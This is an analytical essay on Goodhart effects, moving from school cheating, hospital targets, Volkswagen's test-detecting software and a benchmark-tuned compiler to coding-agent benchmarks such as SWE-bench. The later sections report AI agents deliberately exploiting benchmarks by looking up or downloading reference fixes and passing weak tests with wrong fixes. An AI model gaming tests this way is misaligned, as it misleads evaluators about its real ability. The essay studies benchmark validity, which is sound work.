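Some Chicago teachers raised scores by changing children's answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for this in the answers of every pupil in grades three to seven in the city's schools from 1993 to 2000. They had no access to the answer sheets and couldn't check for erased marks, so they relied on two statistical traces.

One was a large gain that disappeared the following year, which they scored as

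(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

where a rank of 1 means the largest gain in the city and 0 the smallest. A class with middling gains in both years scores 0.5. A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores about 1.8. The other trace was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from half the class, or weak pupils getting the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

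Suspicious answers and large gains that later vanish can each occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two were largely unrelated. But the share of classes with such gains rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used that excess to estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. The table shows gains since the previous spring, in the test's own units.

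| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | no retest | 16.9 | no retest |

The suspected classes lost nearly all of their unusual gains, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept most or all of theirs. This is about as close as any of these cases comes to an experiment on what happens when a shortcut is removed.

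In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also stopped promoting children in some grades who failed to meet a minimum score. Cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in average or high-scoring ones, which had little to fear from the new rules. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy added 0.43 percentage points to the likelihood of cheating on a given subject test, and the promotion rule added about 0.65. These are large increases from a starting rate of 1.1%.

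Even so, such cheating can't have raised the city's average much. Jacob and Levitt estimate that at most about 2% of classrooms cheated on any one subject test. If each inflated its reading gain by the 16 points that disappeared on the retest, the city's average would rise by only 0.3 points, compared with a normal yearly gain of 14.3. The true effect could be larger, because the method often misses milder cheating. In a simulation where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases.

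### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the English health service gave hospital and ambulance trusts annual star ratings based largely on a few key targets. A bad rating embarrassed a trust publicly, and its managers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a very large improvement in the official figures. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. By March 2003, official figures showed that almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

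In 2004/05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported such a wait. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 19-point gap. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients had also noticed some improvement. Without a survey from before the targets, it is hard to tell how much of the gap was caused by pressure to meet them.

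The evidence of manipulation is stronger for ambulance response times. The target was to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A chart of response times normally falls away fairly smoothly, but some trusts' charts had a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. The share of calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also varied, from under 10% to over 50%.

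Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until the department was sure of seeing them in time. Others met a limit on time spent on a trolley by putting the trolley in a hallway and calling it a bed. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which had no target. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight because of the delays and cancellations.

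Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. They suspected that the government preferred not to check them.

Later research on the four-hour target is considerably more favourable. A summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, explains that from 2004 hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours, a threshold later lowered to 95%. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated the policy's effects from the bunching of waits around the four-hour limit. They found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and that doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Deaths among affected patients fell by 14%.

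The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, reports in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* that the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That is a fall of about 3%, so the 14% must refer to something else, probably deaths over a shorter period. The cost was broadly in line with what the health service routinely pays for extra years of life.

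Admitting a patient stops the clock, so the extra admissions look like a way to game the target, though they could also have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues compared patients by severity and hospitals by crowding, and found strong but indirect evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the admissions, saved lives. The official figures exaggerated the improvement, and some trusts falsified theirs, but the same pressure to meet the target also saved lives. The accuracy of a measure therefore only partly determines whether people should be held to it.

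### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car makers in Europe measure fuel consumption in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The result affects sales and, in many countries, the buyer's tax. From 2009, EU law also limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, with fines for exceeding the limits. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so the two figures rise and fall together.

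The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official fuel tests with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and other sources. Its 2018 update of *From Laboratory to Road* found that new cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell by about 30% over that period. These figures imply that emissions on the road fell by only about 10%, from 108 to about 97 if the official 2001 figure is set at 100.

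Some difference between test and real-world fuel use is inevitable, since real drivers use air conditioning and go faster than the old test required, but those factors alone would produce a constant gap. The gap grew partly because generous rules let makers test under favourable conditions and choose settings that few customers would have. It also grew because of systems that switch the engine off at a standstill. These do save fuel on the road, but for most drivers they saved less than in the old test, where the car stood still for nearly a quarter of the time.

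The EU replaced the test in stages from 2017 with a longer and more realistic one. A 2024 ICCT report, using German drivers' records, found that the gap under the new test grew from about 8% for cars from 2018 to about 14% by 2022. The European Commission found larger gaps in data from fuel meters built into cars first registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted about 24% more than their official figures, and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because people charged them far less often than the test assumed. The new test clearly closed some old shortcuts, but the ICCT figures suggest that makers soon found others.

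Volkswagen went further with a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the full nitrogen oxide controls during a test and turned them down on the road. Driving the cars on a road was enough to reveal the difference. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University working with the ICCT put portable equipment in two Volkswagen models and measured emissions of roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

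### A compiler written for the benchmark

In computing, the equivalent of the emissions test is a set of standard programs for measuring processor speed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes the main hardware makers, publishes these programs, and companies use the results to sell servers. The results depend on both the processor and the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions the processor can run. Companies may and should improve their compilers, as long as the improvements would also help other programs.

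In February 2024, SPEC declared more than 2,600 published results non-compliant because of an Intel compiler. SPEC found that the compiler included an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of the code and data of one benchmark program, which converts XML into web pages. The optimisation would have sped up few other programs. SPEC left the scores in its archive with a warning attached and refused to publish any more results that used the optimisation.

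One such trick has a limited effect on the overall score. The suite for whole-number work contains ten programs, and SPEC combines their speed ratios with a geometric mean, multiplying the ten ratios and taking the tenth root. Doubling the speed of one program raises the overall score by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 7%, which would still be enough to matter between rival processors. The case is strong evidence of behaviour that helped only the score, but SPEC's notice didn't measure how far buyers had been misled.

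### Two tests that held up

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for most of the 2010s computer vision researchers competed to label them accurately. They compared models on the same test images year after year, and a higher score could establish a researcher's career. Many people feared that the field had slowly fitted its methods to those images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as possible, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. This suggests that years of competition did not cause the fall, because the newest and best models would then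 have lost the most accuracy.

The new photographs were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each picture showed the object it was supposed to. When they built another test set from the pictures the workers agreed on most, the models did about 2 points better than on the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later showed, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), that random error in the workers' votes had made the new test harder than intended. Correcting for that error left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

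Roelofs and colleagues asked the same question about Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking depends on a separate, private part of the data. Across more than 100 competitions, public and private scores were generally close, with little evidence of serious overfitting. Kaggle's rules help explain this, because an entrant who fits a model too closely to the public data is likely to lose when the private scores come out.

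ImageNet had no such protection, but its size limited how much luck could raise the top score. Researchers usually reported accuracy on 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 50,000), or about 0.2 points. If a thousand equally good models were tested independently, the best would beat the average by roughly 3.2 standard deviations, or only about 0.6 points. On a test with 500 items, the gap would be about 6 points.

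Repeated use of a test is therefore fairly harmless when the test is large and people can raise their scores only by building better models. But these two studies were about gradual overfitting to a test set, so they don't show that a test is safe from a shortcut such as Volkswagen's, which could have worked on any number of new laboratory tests.

### The cases against the four signs

The altered answer sheets in Chicago come closest to showing all four signs of a Goodhart effect. In most of the other cases, nobody blocked the shortcut and then measured how the score changed.

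| Case | Audit measure fell behind | Gap grew with the stakes | Behaviour that helped only the score | Gain vanished when the shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District maths test (Koretz and colleagues) | Yes | Probably; calibration in other districts supports it | Likely, but not observed | Partly; scores fell when the test changed |
| Texas state test (Klein and colleagues) | Yes, though fourth-grade maths also rose on NAEP | Unclear | Likely; cause not established | Not tried |
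| Altered answers in Chicago (Jacob and Levitt) | Yes, on the retest | Yes, in low-scoring classes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass mark in Chicago (Neal and Schanzenbach) | No separate audit; weakest pupils did not gain | Yes, after the reforms | No; pupils near the mark may really have learned more | Not tried |
| English waiting times (Bevan and Hood; Gruber and colleagues) | Patient survey lower, but deaths also fell | Unclear; no earlier survey | Yes | Not tried |
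| Car fuel use (ICCT) | Yes | Yes, though technology changed too | Yes | Partly; the gap shrank, then grew again |
| Volkswagen diesels | Yes, on the road | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| SPEC processor scores | No audit | Unclear | Yes | Not measured |
| ImageNet (Recht and colleagues) | No | No | Little sign of it | No shortcut found |
| Kaggle (Roelofs and colleagues) | No, in most competitions | No clear sign | Little sign of it | No general shortcut found |

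## Passes that were not earned: weak tests, copied fixes and remembered fixes

A benchmark pass is unearned when the agent did not solve the stated problem by its own work. The hidden tests may have accepted a wrong fix, the agent may have found the published fix while working, or the underlying model may have memorized that fix during training.

All three make a score too high. They amount to a Goodhart effect only if pressure to raise the score made them more common.

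### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Contributors wrote the hidden tests to check their own fixes. The tests didn't have to catch mistakes that other people might make, because a maintainer would also read the code. SWE-bench grades fixes with these tests but without a maintainer's review.

The task django\_\_django-16527 shows how a faulty fix can pass. Django's admin pages have a "Save as new" button that copies an existing record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, although copying a record means adding one. The reference fix replaces the "change" permission with the "add" permission. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet added the new check but kept the old one, so users needed both permissions.

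| User may | Button with the reference fix | Button with the agent's fix |
|---|---|---|
| change records only | hidden | hidden |
| add and change records | shown | shown |
| add records but not change them | shown | hidden |

The original tests don't cover the user in the last row, so the agent's fix passed. The fix correctly hides the button from people who aren't allowed to add records, but it also hides it from some people who are.

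*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) caught this error by having GPT-5 write extra tests for Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for the code around each reference fix, then added tests for lines it had missed. Next, it wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passes from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

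Extra tests can also be too strict. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain data. The reference fix happens to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and GPT-5 wrote a test that required this limit, which the issue never mentions. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found overly strict tests in 53 of them and corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected passes to 1,683, about 15%.

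Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One issue asked for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The new test uses a number as the password, and 25 fixes that had passed the old tests fail it. An engineer could reasonably say that passwords are already text and that the issue didn't ask for the conversion. The share of wrong passes would be below 15% under a more lenient standard.

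Earlier researchers had found the same weakness on a smaller scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 paper *SWE-Bench+* showed that agents can pass because the tests are too weak or because the issue text already contains the solution, as it does in the username task. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found 345 wrong passes on the Lite and Verified leaderboards. Some came from a fault in the program that reads the test logs, and others from weak tests. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in either of two columns, but the test only used data with gaps in both.

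The *UTBoost* tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 passes that *SWE-ABS* examined, or about 1%. The newer *SWE-ABS* tests reject about 20%. The number of wrong passes found therefore depends heavily on how thorough the tests are, and the true share may be higher than 20%.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16 points. Dan and colleagues describe a Pro task that requires a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests cover only what happens when the cache fails, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

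### Did competition make the tests weaker?

Contributors wrote the tests before the benchmark existed, so competition can't have shaped them. But agents could have become better at passing weak tests with wrong fixes. Yu and colleagues suspect something like this, and argue that training models to pass tests encourages shallow solutions.

Several companies put more than one version of their agent on the Verified leaderboard in 2025. If they had raised their scores by exploiting weak tests, their scores under the stricter tests should have risen less.

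| Agent | Period in 2025 | Score on the original tests | Score with the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | May to September | 70.6% → 78.8% | 54.2% → 62.2% |
| Refact.ai | May to June | 70.4% → 74.4% | 54.8% → 58.4% |
| Warp | June to September | 71.0% → 75.8% | 52.6% → 62.4% |

TRAE and Refact.ai gained nearly as much on the stricter tests as on the original ones, and Warp gained twice as much. None of them could have aimed for the stricter tests, because those came out later.

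A comparison of models supports the same conclusion. With the same simple scaffold, the stricter tests reject about 28% of the passes of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and about 22% of those of the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude's score falls by more points, 16.4 compared with 6.4, but only because it passes three times as many tasks. Claude scores 51.2 points higher than GPT-4o on the original tests and 41.2 points higher on the stricter ones, so each extra leaderboard point corresponds to about 0.8 points on the stricter tests, compared with about 0.7 for each point of GPT-4o's own score.

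This is fairly good evidence that weak tests inflate scores by a roughly constant proportion. The two scores aren't independent, because only fixes that pass the original tests are run against the stricter ones. Training on tests may also have made every model's fixes somewhat careless, including GPT-4o's. But neither comparison shows that scores became a less reliable measure of ability as the pressure to raise them grew.

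### Fixes that the agent found

The tasks come from public projects, so their fixes are public too. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, ran 40 web searches about 20 Verified tasks. In 35 of the searches, a page related to the task appeared among the first ten results, and 7 searches led directly to the solution. This shows that some solutions can be found online, but not whether any agent looked them up.

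While revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the published fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site that hosts the fixes, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks.

The 237 copied passes that held up show that copying a fix doesn't prove an agent couldn't have solved the task. Discounting all 351 copied passes would lower a score on the 731 public tasks by 48 points, while discounting only the 114 that failed to hold up would lower it by about 16.

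Even those 114 may overstate how much the model depended on copying. Agents don't solve the same tasks on every attempt, so a few passes would have disappeared on a second run anyway. But some of the 237 may be fixes the model remembered. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking access stops an agent from looking up a fix but can't remove one the model learned in training.

A separate repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), gives a better idea of how much luck matters. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures once its makers blocked access to the fixes, while 15 results changed the other way. Suppose that only luck differed between the two runs, and that the agent solves a given task with probability p. Then

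chance of a pass followed by a failure = p × (1 − p)

chance of a failure followed by a pass = (1 − p) × p

For every task, luck alone is as likely to turn a pass into a failure as a failure into a pass, so it should produce about as many changes in each direction. The 15 changes from failure to pass therefore suggest that luck explains roughly 15 of the 186 changes from pass to failure. The other 170 or so probably come from the closed access, although this may also have cut the agent off from material that an honest engineer would use.

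Copying is the best candidate so far for a Goodhart effect. It raises the score but doesn't help with a new bug, which has no published fix to copy. Much of the gain also disappears when agents are blocked from copying. It is still unclear whether pressure to raise scores led agents to copy.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this behaviour across generations of models. Language models read the records of successful runs and flagged those in which the agent had deliberately exploited the benchmark, most notably by accessing the reference fix. The table gives the share of passed tasks on the original SWE-Bench Pro with at least one flagged run.

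| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rise fits the idea that pressure to score well caused the copying. Developers train coding models by rewarding them when tests pass, and if a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one, training does not favor the harder work of writing a new fix. But the rise also fits the simpler explanation that more capable agents are better at finding things. An engineer repairing a known bug would normally check whether someone had already fixed it, and an agent might do the same even without pressure to score well.

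Exploitation also depends on opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 68% of the Pro tasks but only 13% of those on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The model's training was the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from the opportunities each benchmark offered. Luo and colleagues also caution that conditions such as network access varied between the runs they compared, and they treat the trend as purely descriptive. Establishing its cause would require comparing one model before and after its developer rewarded it for passing tests.

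Copying fell in the newest models, which also hints at how many earlier passes depended on it. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer of the compared tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the number of tasks exploited dropped from 71 to none. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. So copying was mostly unnecessary for OpenAI's models, at least by the next generation, but a fair number of Fable 5's passes may have depended on it.

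By late 2026, copying could add almost nothing to the best scores. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 it downloaded the project it was supposed to fix. With network access closed and many of the tasks repaired, the same model solved 99.4%.

### Fixes that the model remembered

Blocking access during a run doesn't prevent a model from reproducing a fix that was in its training data. Before it gave up on Verified, OpenAI checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for remembered fixes. It gave GPT-5 the issue, reference fix and tests for every Verified task, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out any knowledge of the task. A second model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much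 itself.

One of those cases is django\_\_django-11451, a task to stop Django from querying its database when a login attempt has no username. GPT-5 gave the task's number and part of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition from the reference fix, which stops the login if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI describes this as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. Some sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django looks for that when the username is missing. The reference fix checks for a missing username after this step. GPT-5.2's version checks before it, so nobody could log in to those sites. The answer was still useful, and the model had correctly labelled it approximate, but pasting it in would have introduced this bug.

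The evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 remembered a fix is weaker than it looks. Claude recited four lines of code and a comment from a task in the astronomy library Astropy, but the reference fix deletes those lines. Claude had shown only that it remembered the old code, which every agent gets with the task, and GPT-5 had already explained in its question what the fix was meant to stop.

Gemini 3 Flash provides the most convincing case of a remembered fix. Given only the task number, it reproduced the fix for the username task, django\_\_django-11099, including the line numbers. Its pattern began with `^`, as in the final fix, rather than `\A`, as Grosse had suggested in the issue. It also used the `^` pattern when it reproduced the issue text, although the original issue doesn't contain it. A model working from the issue would have been more likely to repeat Grosse's pattern, so Gemini had almost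 certainly been trained on the finished fix.

A probe like this can show that a model has seen a fix, but it's a poor measure of how often memory helps. GPT-5 had the answers and could have hinted at them in ways the checking model missed. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of tasks on which each model's memory was strong. And a model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not produce it when given only a bug report. When OpenAI probed SWE-Bench Pro in the same way, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a whole fix word for word.

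In one task, there is evidence that memory helped GPT-5.2 during the work itself. The hidden tests for django\_\_django-14725 use a new option called `edit_only`, a name the issue doesn't require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, followed by a plan to implement it. Without that memory, it could have written an equally good fix under another name and failed. The memory therefore helped GPT-5.2 pass a test that might have wrongly rejected honest work, which is somewhat different from helping it solve a bug it couldn't otherwise solve.

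This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Even if the model had remembered the fixes for all 31, they would account for only about 6 points of its score on Verified. Memory could also have helped on easier tasks.

### How much memory adds to the score

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by removing tasks a model had probably seen. They first checked whether the model had trained on a project by asking it to complete unusual snippets that recur in that project. Then they checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended, and if it was, they counted the task as contaminated. The method worked well on three open models whose training data they could inspect.

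Scores on the remaining tasks were lower. The largest relative drop among the ten best entries on Verified was 11.8%, compared with 55.9% on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. The two drops are much closer in percentage points.

| Agent | All tasks | Tasks judged clean | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, Verified | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 8.3 | 11.8% |
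| SWE-agent with Llama 4, Multi-SWE-bench | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 8.7 | 55.9% |

The figure for Multi-SWE-bench rests on four solved tasks. Had the agent solved two more, the relative drop would have been 34%.

There is also a problem with the clean tasks on Verified. A fix usually counts as clean because someone later removed or rewrote the code, and such tasks aren't a random sample. Tasks that would take an engineer between one and four hours make up 14% of the clean group but only 8% of the whole benchmark. We can allow for this by assuming that the agent solves clean tasks at its usual rate for each band of difficulty:

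(57 × 164/194 + 91 × 173/261 + 25 × 14/42 + 1 × 1/3) ÷ 174 ≈ 67.3%

The first number in each product is the number of clean tasks in that band, and the fraction is the share of the band that the agent solved on the full benchmark. So about 3 of the 8.3 points come from the clean tasks being harder. The other 5 or so come from contamination, chance and any other difference between the groups. For the highest-scoring entry, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, the same calculation reduces a drop of 4.1 points to 1.6.

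The trend over time is more informative. Wu and colleagues found that the best entry using GPT-4, a model from March 2023, scored 42.5% lower on clean tasks than on all tasks, in relative terms. For Doubao-Seed in 2025, the gap was only 5.2%. Between those two entries, the score on all tasks rose from 22.4% to 78.8%, and the score on clean tasks rose from 12.9% to 74.7%. If remembered fixes had driven the climb, the clean score should have risen much less than the overall score, but it rose slightly more.

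*BenchChecker* only searches for code, so this comparison would miss cases where a model learned about a fix from a discussion or release notes, which is apparently where GPT-5.2 got `edit_only`. The clean group also differs between models because each has its own cutoff date.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test, checking whether agents do better on older tasks, whose fixes have had more time to spread through forks, tutorials and forum posts. Across the 500 Verified tasks, the year of the pull request had almost no correlation with the share of the top ten agents that solved the task (−0.069, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.148 to +0.012). Agents did slightly better on older tasks, as one would expect if they remembered fixes, but the result is compatible with no link. Even a correlation of −0.148 would account for only about 2% of the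 variation between tasks.

That doesn't rule out remembered fixes, because nearly all the tasks are old. Wu and colleagues note that most of the fixes date from before 2023, while the training data of nearly all leading models runs into 2024 or later. The age test therefore mainly compares older and newer fixes that could all have been in the training data. If a model needs only a few copies to learn a fix, it would remember one from 2016 as well as one from 2021. A better comparison would use issues from after the training cutoff, as benchmarks made from fresh issues aim to do.

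Yang and colleagues instead compared each benchmark task with an ordinary bug fix from the same project, of similar date and size, that was never part of SWE-bench. They showed two models the text of each issue, but not the code, and asked which files the fix had changed. An earlier paper, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had reported that models do much better at this on Verified than on other projects. The models may remember the benchmark, or they may do better because people chose Verified's issues for being clear.

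About 30% of the issues named a file that the fix changed, so Yang and colleagues discarded every pair in which either issue did. That removed nearly half of the pairs and left 100. GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%.

Gaps of 10 and 7 points would be substantial if they were real, but the 95% confidence intervals run from −3 to +23 and from −7 to +21. With only 100 pairs, the study can't distinguish a large effect from none. The ordinary bug fixes were also public, so a model might have seen both members of a pair. In that case, the comparison would detect only extra familiarity with the benchmark, not memory of the project in general.

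They also asked the models to reproduce part of each fix. Their program for spotting reproduced lines caught only one of the five answers that human reviewers considered genuine reproductions, so they drew no conclusion from this test.

The broader point of the audit by Yang and colleagues is that exposure to a fix and an effect on the score need separate evidence. Evidence that a model could have trained on a fix, or can recite one, is enough to show exposure. Showing an effect requires finding tasks the model would have failed without remembering the fix. OpenAI's probe is good evidence of exposure. The evidence for an effect is the `edit_only` case and a few points in *BenchChecker* that may have other causes.

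Models would probably have been trained on the fixes even if nobody had been trying to raise their scores. The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training code models, contains all 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and about 79% of the fixes, so a developer who used it would train on most of the answers by accident.

Pressure could still affect whether developers remove the fixes they know about. But if companies had increasingly kept such data to raise their scores, the gap between all tasks and clean tasks would probably have grown after 2023. Instead, it shrank.

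## Scores near the ceiling: broken tasks and ties among the leaders

Weak tests and copied fixes make benchmark scores too high, but other faults make them too low. In a wrongful rejection, the hidden tests fail a change that does what the issue asked. These errors hardly matter while agents fail most tasks, but they matter more as scores rise. If 82 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are impossible to pass honestly, an agent that scores 30% fails 350 tasks, and fewer than a quarter of those failures come from the impossible ones. An agent that scores 80% fails only 100 tasks, and 82 of those failures don't reflect its ability.

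The figure of 82 comes from an audit of SWE-bench Verified.

### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks, or 59.4%.

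In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details of the human fix that a correct solution doesn't need. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for features not described in the issue. The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. The task is to stop pyreverse from ignoring type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. An agent that handles type hints correctly but gives its function another name still fails, because the test file crashes on the import before any test runs.

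The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Since 17 × 17 leaves no remainder when divided by 17, x = 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it. That is easy to fix, but the human pull request closed three issues at once and also made the function work when p is not prime. The agent sees only one of those issues, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the other tests.

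An independent audit supports OpenAI's judgment of these two tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the tasks and records of agents' attempts. Claude rated both tasks seriously flawed without having read OpenAI's article. The researchers checked 25 of its serious findings on Verified by hand and confirmed 23.

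When Wang and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard without the seriously flawed tasks, the top score rose from 79.2% to 84.1%. Removing the tasks with minor flaws as well raised it to 90.8%. The flawed tasks had made the agents look somewhat less capable than they were, but even the best agents of late 2025 failed about 9% of the tasks in which the audit found no fault.

Difficulty ratings from 2024 also suggest that some tasks go unsolved partly because they are hard, not only because they are flawed. Liu and colleagues found 285 tasks that all ten of the highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard solved and 51 that none of them did. Before any of these agents existed, developers had rated 49% of the 285 as less than 15 minutes' work, but only 14% of the 51.

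### A ceiling of about 83.6%

Consider an agent that does exactly what each issue asks and never guesses what else the tests might want. It passes every sound task and none of the flawed ones:

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 418 ÷ 500 = 83.6%

This ceiling is a rough estimate. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, and some of them may be flawed too. Probably few of them are impossible, because o3 passed them consistently, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because an agent can pass some flawed tests with a good guess. For example, the file that pylint's tests import `get_annotation` from also has a function called `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows local naming habits might well choose the right name. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate of Verified at 5–10%, which would mean a ceiling of 90–95%.

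The flawed tasks make even scores below the ceiling hard to interpret. An agent that scores 80.9% might have solved about 97% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones. A clearly worse engineer could get the same score by solving 89% of the sound tasks and passing 31 flawed ones through memory or luck. GPT-5.2 passed that many almost impossible tasks.

### Scores above the ceiling

Within months several models were far above 83.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives an average of 96.0% on Verified over five trials. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran many models in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. In September 2026 its top three were Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%.

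An agent that scores 96% fails 20 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible for anyone, the agent would have passed the other 62.

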